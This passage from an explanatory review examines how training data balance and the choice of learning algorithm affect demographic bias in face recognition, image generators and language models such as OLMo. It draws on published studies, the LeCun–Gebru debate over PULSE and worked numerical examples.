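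Raising the share of women in the training data from 50% to 75% narrowed the gap mostly by worsening results for men. This was clearest on IJB-B, a harder set of photographs and video frames from the web, where the gap fell from 24.6 to 14.0 points because the rate for men dropped from 51.7% to 38.2%. The rate for women also dropped, from 27.2% to 24.2%.

Men did best after all-male training in 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset, method and test group, while women did best after all-female training in only 6.

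### Larger training sets with an uneven mix

Developers often have to choose between a balanced dataset and a larger unbalanced one. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, August 2026) allows a comparison. It mainly presents a new training method that pushes apart the embeddings of similar-looking people, but the researchers also trained ordinary ArcFace networks on both BUPT sets. They tested these networks on RFW and on Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), which is balanced by both race and gender.

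They applied one threshold to everyone, as a real system usually would, and measured inequality with a Gini coefficient. This is different from the Gini balance index, because it compares error rates instead of group sizes. For *D* groups with error rates *e* and a mean error rate *ē*, it is

*D*/(*D* − 1) × Σ|*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*| / (2*D*²*ē*),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of groups. It is 0 if all groups have the same error rate and 1 if one group has all the errors. Four groups with false match rates of 1, 1, 1 and 5 in 10,000 would score 0.5.

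| Test set | Training set | True matches accepted | Inequality in false matches | Inequality in false non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFW | Balanced | 74.1% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| RFW | Larger, unbalanced | 78.5% | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| BFW | Balanced | 76.6% | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| BFW | Larger, unbalanced | 74.9% | 0.82 | 0.13 |

On RFW, the larger training set looks at least as good on every measure. On BFW, the model trained on it accepted fewer true matches and had nearly twice the inequality in false matches, but less inequality in false non-matches. A developer could therefore prefer either set, depending on the benchmark and the kind of error.

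The false match results on RFW are fragile because they seem to rest on only about 11 false matches. The published coefficients move in steps of about 0.06, and with four groups of equal size, moving one false match to the next group in rank changes the coefficient by 2/(3*K*), where *K* is the total number of false matches. The increase on BFW is more convincing because it appeared to some degree with all six training methods that Linghu and colleagues tried on both training sets. But the two training sets differ in size as well as balance, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of balance.

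Which training set looks fairer can also depend on the measure of disparity. Kolla and Savadamuthu compared BUPT-Balancedface with MS1MV3, a set of about 5 million photographs that is 76% Caucasian. The network trained on MS1MV3 was more accurate for every race. The standard deviation of accuracy across races was almost the same for both networks, at 1.16 points with MS1MV3 and 1.13 with BUPT-Balancedface. But the highest error rate for any race was 3.7 times the lowest with MS1MV3, compared with 1.9 times with BUPT-Balancedface.

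*SynthFaces* (2026) found a similar trade-off with synthetic faces. A network trained on balanced synthetic faces had the smallest ratio between races' error rates on four of five benchmarks. The average ratio was 1.10, compared with 1.53 for Vec2Face, another synthetic dataset. However, the network trained on balanced faces had lower overall accuracy.

### Equal numbers of unequal photographs

When balanced data don't give equal accuracy, the cause may still lie in the data. In the ArcFace experiments by Gwilliam and colleagues, the variance ranged from 0.6 to 46.7 across the 89 mixes, although the network, the method and the number of photographs stayed the same. Balance in these experiments means only that each group has the same number of people or photographs, and those photographs can differ in many other ways.

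Image quality can also affect the accuracy gap between groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu found that African faces had the highest quality scores in both BUPT-Balancedface and RFW, and Asian faces the lowest. This might help explain why African faces made such good training data, though they warn that the program that scored quality could be biased. Wang and Deng tested quality more directly by adding blur and noise to the RFW photographs. The accuracy gap between Caucasian and African faces widened, even for networks trained on balanced data.

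Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs. This mismatch may partly explain why an ArcFace network trained only on Asian faces judged about 66% of Asian test pairs correctly, while one trained only on Caucasian faces judged about 73% correctly. The photographs also came from different sources, because Wang and Deng found too few Asian and Indian celebrities in their original collection and downloaded more through Google.

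Accuracy also depends on variety within a group. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people of each race and 10 photographs per person, then added 12,500 photographs of one race, either five more of each existing person or 10 each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people improved accuracy more than adding new people in all but one comparison. A balance index based on the number of photographs would give both versions the same score.

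Groups also differ in how well a network can recognise them after learning from other groups. When Kolla and Savadamuthu removed African faces from the four-race training set, accuracy on African faces fell by 11.8 points, whereas removing Caucasian faces lowered accuracy on Caucasian faces by 4.9 points. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) studied face detection, the task of finding faces in a picture. They similarly found that leaving Black faces out of training increased the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group.

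Finally, the race labels are crude. Wang and Deng assigned people to categories using their recorded nationality and a commercial face analysis service. Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, relabelled RFW by visible features such as skin type, eyelids, nose and hair. A network trained on racially balanced data was 89.7% accurate for people with monolid eyes and 93.8% accurate for people with other eyes. The gaps between feature groups were larger than those between the four races, but part of the increase could be because Yucer and colleagues built their own test pairs from especially difficult photographs. A newer Brazilian benchmark, *UFPR-PEs* (2026), uses people's self-declared race or colour.

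Better photographs may not remove every gap. Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, found that face recognition remained less accurate for women when photographs were limited to neutral expressions, to level heads or to uncovered foreheads, and when the training data was balanced. Some groups may have a higher minimum error rate, but unequal accuracy after balanced training isn't enough to establish that.

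### Why the fairest mix changes with the benchmark

The fairest training mix is the one that brings the groups' error rates closest together, and those rates depend on the test photographs. RFW pairs different people of the same race who look alike, while BFW pairs different people at random. If a benchmark's Asian pairs are unusually hard, a training set with extra Asian faces might give equal accuracy on that benchmark but make the network more accurate on Asian faces than on others when the pairs are equally difficult.

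The people in each group also differ between benchmarks. Using a program that guesses gender, Kolla and Savadamuthu estimated that women make up 1.6% of RFW's African category, compared with 26% to 32% of the other three. If a training mix appears fair to African faces on RFW, that result therefore comes almost entirely from men. A model trained on that mix could still be less accurate for darker-skinned women, the group for whom Buolamwini and Gebru found high error rates in gender classification. BFW has equal numbers of women and men, so it would be more likely to reveal the problem.

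Photographic conditions can also change the results. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (2019) reports that four algorithms became more accurate on both African American and Caucasian faces when tested only on photographs that met passport standards. It cautions that estimates of racial bias vary with the test data.

Thresholds are another source of disagreement. Many studies choose a separate threshold for each race to maximise accuracy for that race. Linghu and colleagues strongly discourage this because it hides the gaps that a shared threshold can cause, as it can in medical imaging.

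The fairest mix was also picked from many, and the lowest of 89 variances will probably be low partly by chance, so that mix needs a fresh test. Gwilliam and colleagues evaluated all their mixes on RFW, so their results don't show whether the 60% African mix would also be fairer on BFW.

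## Associations in web data and in the models trained on them

Face verification has a right answer, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't, whereas a picture of a nurse can correctly show a woman or a man. Over a thousand requests for a picture of a nurse, an image generator will produce some mix of the two. That mix depends on what the generator learned about nurses in particular, and the overall shares of women and men in its training data are a poor predictor of it.

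For an image generator, the imbalance that matters is the association between a group and the concept in the request. The earlier collection of captioned photographs has 500 women and 500 men, so it scores 1 on every balance index for sex, but women appear in 90 of the 100 pictures captioned "nurse". If they appear in only 10 of the 100 captioned "engineer", a generator that reproduces its data faithfully will draw women for 90% of requests for a nurse and 10% of requests for an engineer.

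The same is true of models that match text with images, for example to rank photographs in a search for "nurse", and of language models, which continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" or "he". These tasks have no recorded outcome for each person, so researchers can't calculate a true positive rate. Instead, they compare the strength of an association in the training data with its strength in the model's output.

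### Labelling 200 million people

To compare a model's bias with imbalance in its training data, researchers need to know who appears in the data, and web datasets don't include that information. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides it for a public collection of about 400 million web images, each paired with the text that accompanied it online. Developers have used this collection to train several CLIP models, which turn images and texts into embeddings and score how well they match.

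The researchers used a detection program to draw a box around each person and discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. Three vision-language models then labelled the perceived gender of the person in each of 3 million sampled boxes. The researchers chose 100,000 of these boxes, and the three models agreed on nearly all of them. They used this set to train and test a classifier, which then labelled the full dataset.

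Two human annotators checked 648 of the images. The classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when the annotators found the image unclear. Race was harder to classify, and the classifier's agreement with the annotators was 0.64, compared with 0.65 between the annotators themselves, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

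About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The associations are much more skewed than these shares. In images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words, Girrbach and colleagues found men 57% more often than their share of the dataset would imply, Black people 51% more often, and Middle Eastern people 206% more often, or about three times the expected rate. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often than expected. A group can therefore be rare in a dataset and still be strongly associated with a concept.

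### Scoring the data and the models

To test whether such skews carry over into models, Girrbach and colleagues scored both the data and each model. They used two lists of social categories, which include occupations such as "sailor", roles such as "client" and some adjectives. They kept the categories that occurred at least 100 times in LAION-400M, 2,261 from one list and 356 from the other.

The researchers calculated the data score for a category by taking every caption that contained the word, keeping those whose image showed only women or only men, and finding the percentage that showed women.

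A CLIP model doesn't produce pictures to count, so its score compares similarities. For each category, the researchers measured how closely the model matched the word to a set of photographs of women and a set of photographs of men:

score = (mean similarity to women − mean similarity to men) / standard deviation of the similarities over all the photographs.

Suppose "nurse" has a mean similarity of 0.25 to the women and 0.22 to the men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The score is 1.5, so the model links the word with women. A negative score would link it with men.

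They prompted Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators released in 2022, with "A picture of a" followed by the category. They kept images that showed exactly one person whose gender was recognisable, aimed for 100 of these per category, and calculated the share that showed women.

The data scores predicted the model scores well. For one CLIP model and the longer list of categories, a linear fit on the data scores explained 71% of the variance in the model's scores with photographs from LAION-400M, and 57% and 64% with two other sets of photographs. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion tested, the fit explained 64% and 63% of the variance. These relationships are much stronger than most of those between balance indices and disparities in tabular data.

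Correlations were lower for the shorter list of categories, probably because it includes more general words that often describe things other than people. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white. The strongest evidence that data predict a model's associations therefore concerns only perceived binary gender.

### What the fit leaves open

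Girrbach and colleagues report that co-occurrences in the data linearly predict 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. This figure describes how well the data predict the order of the categories and the relative spacing between them. It doesn't measure the size of the bias, so it doesn't show that the data cause 60–70% of the bias and the learner causes the rest.

The share of variance that training data explains doesn't show whether a model amplifies or reduces the skew in that data. Suppose women appear in 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of the training pictures for five occupations. One generator draws women 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, which doubles every departure from an even split. Another draws them 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the time, which halves every departure. A third draws 20 percentage points fewer women than the data for every occupation. A straight line explains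 100% of the variance in all three cases. For CLIP, the size of the skew in the data can't be compared with the size of the skew in the model, because the data score is a percentage and the model score is a difference in similarity.

The unexplained 30–40% doesn't measure the learner's contribution either. A share calculated from 100 generated images has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so some of the scatter is chance. Some may also come from indirect associations in the data, since Girrbach and colleagues counted only direct co-occurrences. For example, if "wrench" often appears with "mechanic" and also with men, it can link mechanics with men even in captions whose images show no man. A curve explained only 1 to 3 percentage points more than the straight line.

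The fit doesn't establish a cause, because the researchers didn't train new models on altered data. For Stable Diffusion, they also assumed that associations in LAION-400M resemble those in LAION-5B, a larger collection, because the versions they tested were trained on subsets of LAION-5B.

An earlier experiment did change the training images. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) took 2.8 million captioned images and used Stable Diffusion to generate new versions from the captions. They replaced between 20% and 100% of the originals with the generated versions, trained a CLIP model at each level and repeated the process three times. If Stable Diffusion exaggerated skews and the new models learned them, the gaps between groups should have grown steadily.

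The gap between age groups in how reliably the model retrieved the right image widened. The gap between women and men narrowed, and the gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same on one test set. About half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. Chen, Hirota and colleagues suggest that the original images were already about as skewed as the generated ones, and that blurred faces in the generated images hid the features a model would need to learn about groups. Redrawing an image changes much more than who is in it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of associations.

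### Female mechanics and the captions that mention them

A direct test of amplification compares the share of women in the training pictures with the share in the generated pictures. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, ran this test for 62 occupations and found that much of the apparent amplification came from how the comparison was made.

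The researchers generated 500 images per occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They also randomly sampled 500 training captions that mentioned each occupation. They measured amplification as how much further the gender ratio was from an even split in the generated images than in the training images. For "engineer", women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones, which are 25 and 40 points from an even split, so the amplification was 15 points. Across all occupations and prompts, the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.6 points.

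But about 60% of the training captions stated the person's gender, while none of the prompts did. People also tend to mention gender when it's unexpected. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose the training data contain 80 photographs of male mechanics and 20 of female mechanics. Removing the images whose captions state a gender leaves 56 men and about 6 women, so the share of women falls from 20% to about 10%. A generator that learned perfectly from the remaining images would draw women about 10% of the time when asked for a mechanic, and would seem to have halved their share compared with the full dataset. In the real data for "engineer", women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the others. The model also generated women 10% of the time.

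Captions and prompts differed in meaning too. Training captions with the word "president" included presidents of companies and local business associations, while the generator mostly drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore selected the 500 captions per occupation worded most like each prompt. The table shows how the measured amplification fell, in percentage points.

| Training captions used for comparison | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" | Average of four prompts |
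|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the occupation | 10.2 | 17.6 | 12.6 |
| Those without gender words | 6.5 | 13.6 | 8.7 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 3.6 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 1.1 | 8.7 | 4.4 |

Finally, they removed the mismatch by using the training captions themselves as prompts. Average amplification was then 0.7 points overall and 2.1 points for captions without gender words. The second figure is more informative, because the overall average is low partly due to captions that stated the gender. For those captions, the generated image matched the gender in the training image 98% of the time, which left little room for amplification.

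Some amplification remains unexplained, especially for portrait photos. The analysis also excludes occupations whose imbalance reversed between the training images and the generated ones, even though a reversal is a large change. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a component from CLIP, whose training data aren't public, so that component may have introduced associations from outside Stable Diffusion's training data.

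The correction doesn't change what someone who types a short prompt gets. The generator still draws nine men for every woman when asked for an engineer. The correction does change the explanation, because most of the skew was already in the part of the training data that resembles the prompt. Small changes in wording can even reverse the direction of the skew. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

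This mismatch affects Girrbach and colleagues' study too. Their data score includes captions that state a gender, but their prompts for Stable Diffusion don't state one. A score based only on captions without gender words might predict the generated images better.

### Jobs in the text behind OLMo

A similar test is possible for language models whose developers have published the training data. The Allen Institute for AI published Dolma, the collection of web pages, books and other text on which it trained OLMo 7B, a language model from 2024. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. The highest female share was 85%, for "homemaker".

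The researchers then gave the model neutral, positive and negative openings to complete, such as "On a typical day, the" followed by an occupation. They kept only the completions that used words for a single gender. Completions from the base model, which had been trained on raw text but not yet post-trained, largely followed Dolma. They under-represented women in most occupations, and the share of women in each occupation correlated strongly with the share in Dolma for every type of prompt and every sampling setting.

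The base model also exaggerated the pattern. The average occupation was 25 points from an even split in Dolma and 35 points in its output. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification slight in one place and significant in another.

How much of it came from the model is uncertain, for the same reason as with images. A sentence in Dolma such as "She called the plumber" links plumbers with women, even if the plumber is a man. When the model writes a story about a plumber's typical day, most of the pronouns refer to the plumber. The count from the data therefore understates gender differences between occupations that show clearly in the model's output. Nobody has matched the training sentences to the prompts here, as Seshadri and colleagues did for image captions.

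### Diseases and race in The Pile

Counts from the training data were much less predictive for race. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) of terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. Their source was The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. They chose two families of language models, Pythia and Mamba, that were trained only on The Pile.

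The researchers measured the models' associations with ten sentence templates, such as one stating that patients with a given disease are usually from a given group in America. For each disease, they filled in each group in turn and recorded the probability the model assigned to each sentence. They then ranked the groups by probability and compared this ranking with the ranking by counts.

White people were the most frequently mentioned racial group for 87 of the 89 diseases. The models usually ranked either Black or white people first, and their top group generally matched the counts poorly. Indigenous people came second to last by count for 86 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people there for almost all diseases. Pacific Islanders came last in both the counts and the models' rankings. Rankings of gender groups agreed better, although larger models followed the training data less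 closely than smaller ones did. According to the study's list of contributions, differences in the data align with the models' scores, which is hard to reconcile with these results for race.

Neither ranking isolates an association between a group and a disease. A group name that is common throughout the data will appear near most diseases, as names for white people did in The Pile. Girrbach and colleagues avoided this problem with crime words by comparing each count with the group's overall share. The models' scores have the same weakness, because a common word such as "white" may be likely in any sentence. The disease counts also include phrases unrelated to race, such as "white blood cells", because the researchers lacked the computing power to filter them out.

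Such counts are fragile. A companion study, *Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), counted racial and gender terms in 100-word windows around mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama, another large text collection. Black people accounted for 46% of the racial mentions and white people for 38%, reversing the order of the two leading groups. The studies used different texts, diseases and windows, and "black" is ambiguous in the same way as "white". Another possible reason is that writers often leave race out when a patient is white, which lowers the count for white people even when articles are mostly about them. While 43% of disease mentions had a gender term nearby, only 8% had a racial term, which could help explain why race is harder to trace from data to model.

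Hansen and colleagues also compared their counts with cases that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, wrote when asked to describe a patient with each disease. For hypertension, Black people were modestly over-represented in the text and very heavily over-represented in GPT-4's cases. For tuberculosis, Hispanic people were under-represented in the text but over-represented in GPT-4's cases. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data, so RedPajama is only a stand-in for it. Still, the researchers suggest that a model could learn some links indirectly, for example by connecting a group with poverty and poverty with a disease, which a count of direct mentions would miss.

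These associations do not amount to medical knowledge. The Pythia and Mamba rankings had almost no correlation with actual US prevalence for the 15 diseases for which Chen, Gallifant and colleagues found reliable figures. A later paper, *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025), asked language models about prescribing opioids. Models trained on a healthcare dataset overprescribed for some ethnic groups and underprescribed for elderly patients, a different pattern from that of models trained on general web text. Bias also varied with the models' architecture, often unpredictably.

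### Post-training and the shift towards women

After pretraining a language model on raw text, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and usually train it further on preferences, using pairs of better and worse answers. These later datasets are far smaller, but they can change the model's associations a great deal.

In OLMo 7B, fine-tuning and preference training reversed the overall direction of the skew. After fine-tuning on conversations, the model described women much more often, and the average distance from an even split fell from 35 to 21 points. After further training on preferences, it over-represented women in most occupations, and the average distance rose to 25 points. This matches the average distance in Dolma, its pretraining data, but the skew is mostly in the other direction. Because the score ignores direction, an auditor who used it alone would wrongly conclude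 that the final model had returned to Dolma's skew.

The data used in post-training leaned towards men at both stages. In the conversations, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the contrast between accepted and rejected answers pushed the model towards women.

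This could happen even though neither the accepted nor the rejected answers favour women. Preference training makes accepted answers more likely relative to rejected ones, so it can strengthen whatever distinguishes the two sets. If the accepted answers mention women somewhat more often than the rejected ones, training can raise the model's share of mentions of women above the share in the accepted answers. The researchers didn't test this by retraining the model on altered preference data. They also used different prompts before and after post-training, because a base model continues text while a tuned model answers questions, and the difference in prompts could account for part of the change.

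In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) examined four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3: the base model, then the model after fine-tuning on conversations, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers.

The researchers asked each version for short stories about workers in 15 occupations, with or without a university education, and did not specify the worker's gender. They generated 20 stories for each combination of version, occupation and education at each of four sampling settings, for a total of 9,600. Another language model classified each worker as male or female based on names, pronouns and other cues. On other stories, whose prompts did specify a gender, its classification matched the prompt 90.5% of the time.

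The odds that a story was about a woman rose at every stage. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the effect in percentage points depends on an occupation's initial share of stories about women. The last two columns of the table convert the study's ratios into shares for an occupation where 50% of the base model's stories are about women and one where 10% are.

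| Version | Odds relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| After preference training | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 | 76% | 26% |

Differences between occupations were far larger than these changes and persisted throughout. The odds of a woman were about 8 times higher for a secretary than for an artist, and more than 150 times lower for a carpenter than for an artist. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training added women across occupations but left the stereotypes in place. They cite Philip Resnik's argument that language models are biased by design.

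The fine-tuning data don't explain the shift in any obvious way. Among 2.1 million pairs of requests and answers, female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, or about 52% of all gendered words. Mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. An auditor would have predicted almost no change from the first count and a shift towards men from the second.

The fine-tuning data, rather than the training algorithm, could still have caused the shift. The researchers assigned a gender to each mention of an occupation by classifying the user's side of the conversation, but fine-tuning usually teaches a model to produce the assistant's side. The model may also have learned a broader association than the one between gender and occupation. If the example answers include stories whose invented characters are usually women, a model could learn to make characters female in general, even though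 those stories would barely change the count for "engineer" or the total number of female words. Removing or rewriting the stories and fine-tuning the base model again would test this.

The largest step in the table, from the base model to the fine-tuned one, also coincides with a change of prompt. The base model was given the opening of a story to continue, while the later versions were asked to write one. Comparisons among the later versions are more reliable because they shared the same prompts. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.4 between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this smaller increase is less certain because the intervals are wide and overlap. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) used a different measure of bias and found a rise over the same stages, from 35.8% after fine-tuning to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

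Post-training can also change how a model describes people whose gender the prompt specifies. Gadhia and colleagues measured how much the content of the stories varied. In the base model, stories about women varied slightly more than stories about men, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Post-training increased the variety for men much more than for women, so in the final model the stories about men varied more, by about 0.5 standard deviations. Counting how often women appear would not have revealed this reversal.

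Other models besides OLMo also shifted towards women after post-training. In the *Cross-Care* experiments with English sentences, every post-trained version of Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, associated diseases with women more often and with Black people less often than the base model did. None came closer to the real prevalence figures. The effect depended on language, as Llama and Mistral models favoured women in Chinese sentences and men in French ones. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

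The OLMo 3 results come from one fairly small model, 15 occupations and English prompts. The researchers chose the occupations partly based on the base model's outputs, which could have exaggerated its skew toward women. However, for nearly all of the 84 occupations they considered, the base model wrote about women at a higher rate than their share of US workers in that occupation.

The base model of the older OLMo 7B did the opposite, writing about women too rarely. The two models were trained on different data, but they were also given different prompts. Thaler and colleagues had OLMo 7B continue a plain sentence about a worker's day. The prompt for OLMo 3's base model introduced a personal narrative that would fill in missing details, and listed name, gender and ethnicity as examples. Personal narratives may feature women more often than other web text does, so each base model could be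 reflecting a different part of its training data. Giving both models the same prompts would show whether the difference comes from the models or the prompts.

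## What it means for bias to arise inside the model

After fine-tuning, OLMo 3 wrote about women more often, although its fine-tuning data mentioned women and men almost equally. Some people would say that training created this skew, and others would say that it was already in the data in a form that nobody counted. AI researchers had a similar argument in 2020 about a picture of a face.

### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

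In June 2020, a Twitter user posted a face generated by PULSE, a program that turns low-resolution faces into sharp ones. The input was a blurred but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, and the output was a white man's face. PULSE generates a realistic face that matches the input when shrunk, and many different faces can match the same input.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased". He blamed the mostly white faces the program was trained on and predicted that the same system, trained on faces from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades* and then co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

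According to VentureBeat, LeCun then said he had not meant that data alone cause bias, but maintained that they did in PULSE. In tweets reproduced by the online magazine The Gradient, he listed five sources of bias: the data, the features, the architecture, the objective and the way people deploy the system. He still considered data the main source in modern networks, which learn their own features from raw inputs. He wrote that choosing logistic regression or one of two kinds of neural network would not make a system intrinsically biased towards certain people.

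Several researchers disagreed, including David Ha, then at Google. Synced (2020) quotes him arguing that measuring progress on biased data also introduces bias into a learner's inductive biases, the assumptions it uses to generalise beyond its examples. On this view, an architecture can carry bias from older datasets.

Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, predicted that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, and that more people might look black if it minimised absolute error. A simple example supports his view that the objective matters, but not the direction he predicted. Suppose 100 photographs look identical when blurred, and the true brightness of a patch of skin is 0.8 in 80 of them and 0.3 in the other 20. Squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.7, which is off by 0.1 for the lighter faces and 0.4 for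 the darker ones. Absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.8, which is correct for the lighter faces and off by 0.5 for the darker ones. With the same photographs, the gap in error between the groups is therefore 0.3 when the system minimises squared error and 0.5 when it minimises absolute error.

*The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* (2021), an essay critical of Gebru's side, objects that nobody in the exchange showed that PULSE was biased independently of its training data. But LeCun's thought experiment changes only the training faces and keeps the same program. Even if he is right about Senegal, a different program trained on the same mostly white collection might have done better with Obama.

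### Hooker's argument

Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain, published a fuller reply to the data-only view in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021). She argues that developers can't fully repair their data and that their design choices change which groups bear a model's errors, so developers share responsibility for the harm.

She argues against relying on repairing the data because resampling or reweighting it is expensive. Developers must also know in advance which attributes cause the trouble and have complete labels for those attributes and all their proxies. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* adds that it is far from obvious what counts as a proxy for race.

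One objection is that a partial repair can still be worthwhile. In Schrouff and colleagues' digit experiment, balancing the colours helped a great deal until the images contained a second cue, the situation Hooker describes.

Bias can arise even when the data contain no errors to correct. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020 and then had trouble hiring enough teachers. Because of this order, pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons.

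The difficulty of repairing data does not show that any bias arises in the model. Someone who agrees with LeCun can accept that data cannot be fully repaired and conclude that bias from data will persist. The difficulty still matters in practice because, if data will stay imperfect, developers need to know which learning algorithms do the least harm with them.

Only Hooker's claim about design choices concerns the learner. The research group FinRegLab, in a summary of the article, gives two of Hooker's examples: how long a model is trained and whether it uses differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. Both can affect accuracy for groups with few records.

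*The Fight for Ethics in AI's Lossy Compression Problem* objects that in all such examples the model keeps what is common in the data and drops what is rare, much as a compressed photograph loses fine detail. On this view, the real cause of the bias is that some groups are rare in the data.

But the learning algorithm affects how much gets dropped. Stinson gives the example of k-means, which sorts data points into a chosen number of clusters by keeping them close to the clusters' centres. If the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small, distant one, k-means with two clusters can put both centres in the large group, because that gives the lowest total distance. Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective so that each group got its own centre, even though the small group was just as rare as before.

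Responsibility is harder to establish, because someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it. Some developers interviewed for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* felt no obligation to correct bias they hadn't intended. One said, "we're using the data we can get". Moral responsibility is also difficult to assign when several people cause an outcome, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) calls the problem of many hands.

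Stinson answers part of this by distinguishing where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, she defines recklessness as knowingly creating an unreasonable risk, and negligence as overlooking a risk that one should have noticed. By that standard, a designer who could easily have found an equally accurate learner with a smaller gap, but never looked, may well be negligent. If no better learner existed, Hooker's argument gives little reason to blame the designer for the choice. Locating the bias in the data doesn't excuse the developers either, since someone chose PULSE's collection of faces.

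### Keeping the data and changing the learner

The claim that a learner contributes to a disparity becomes testable once we define it. Let *G*(*L*, *D*) be the disparity of the models that learner *L* produces from data *D*, averaged over many random seeds. Every model faces the same test set and the same measure. Learner *L* contributes to the disparity, compared with another learner *L*′, if

*G*(*L*, *D*) ≠ *G*(*L*′, *D*).

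Comparing a learner with *L*′ is informative only when the two have similar accuracy and a developer could reasonably use either. If *L*′ always produced a model that refuses everybody, it would have no gap in approvals, so almost any useful learner would "contribute" compared with it.

Saying that bias arises inside the model also requires a boundary between data and learner, and where that boundary lies is partly a matter of convention. LeCun's preferred remedy was to show a network every category equally often during training. In a reply that The Gradient reproduces, Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that this is also an algorithmic choice. The lender could change the data by copying group B's records several times in the file, or change the learner by having the training program give those records more weight. Both methods may produce the same model.

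The "learner" does not include everything that designers decide. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a health algorithm that used the cost of care as a stand-in for medical need, and calls this a flawed design choice. Under the definition here, replacing cost with a better measure of need counts as changing the data, not the learner, because it changes the recorded outcomes.

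When groups have no relevant differences, a model that doesn't use group membership will not create a disparity between them, except by chance. Suppose that applicants in A and B have the same mix of incomes, debts and other features, and that people with the same features repay at the same rate in both groups. A model that uses only those features will then approve the same share of applicants from each group, and the same share of those who would repay, apart from chance. This holds for every algorithm, even if the lender has 800 records from A and 200 from B.

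In this strict sense, the stronger claim is false unless the model uses group membership. The claim can be true if "no relevant difference" means only that the groups have equal sizes and base rates, because the features may still work differently for the two groups.

### Two learners and two datasets

Suppose a developer tries two learners on a balanced dataset and a skewed one and measures these gaps, in percentage points.

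| | Balanced data | Skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Learner 2 | 2 | 12 |

The choice of learner makes no difference with balanced data but changes the gap by 8 points with skewed data. Skewing the data adds 2 points to the gap with learner 1 and 10 with learner 2, so the effect of the data also depends on the learner.

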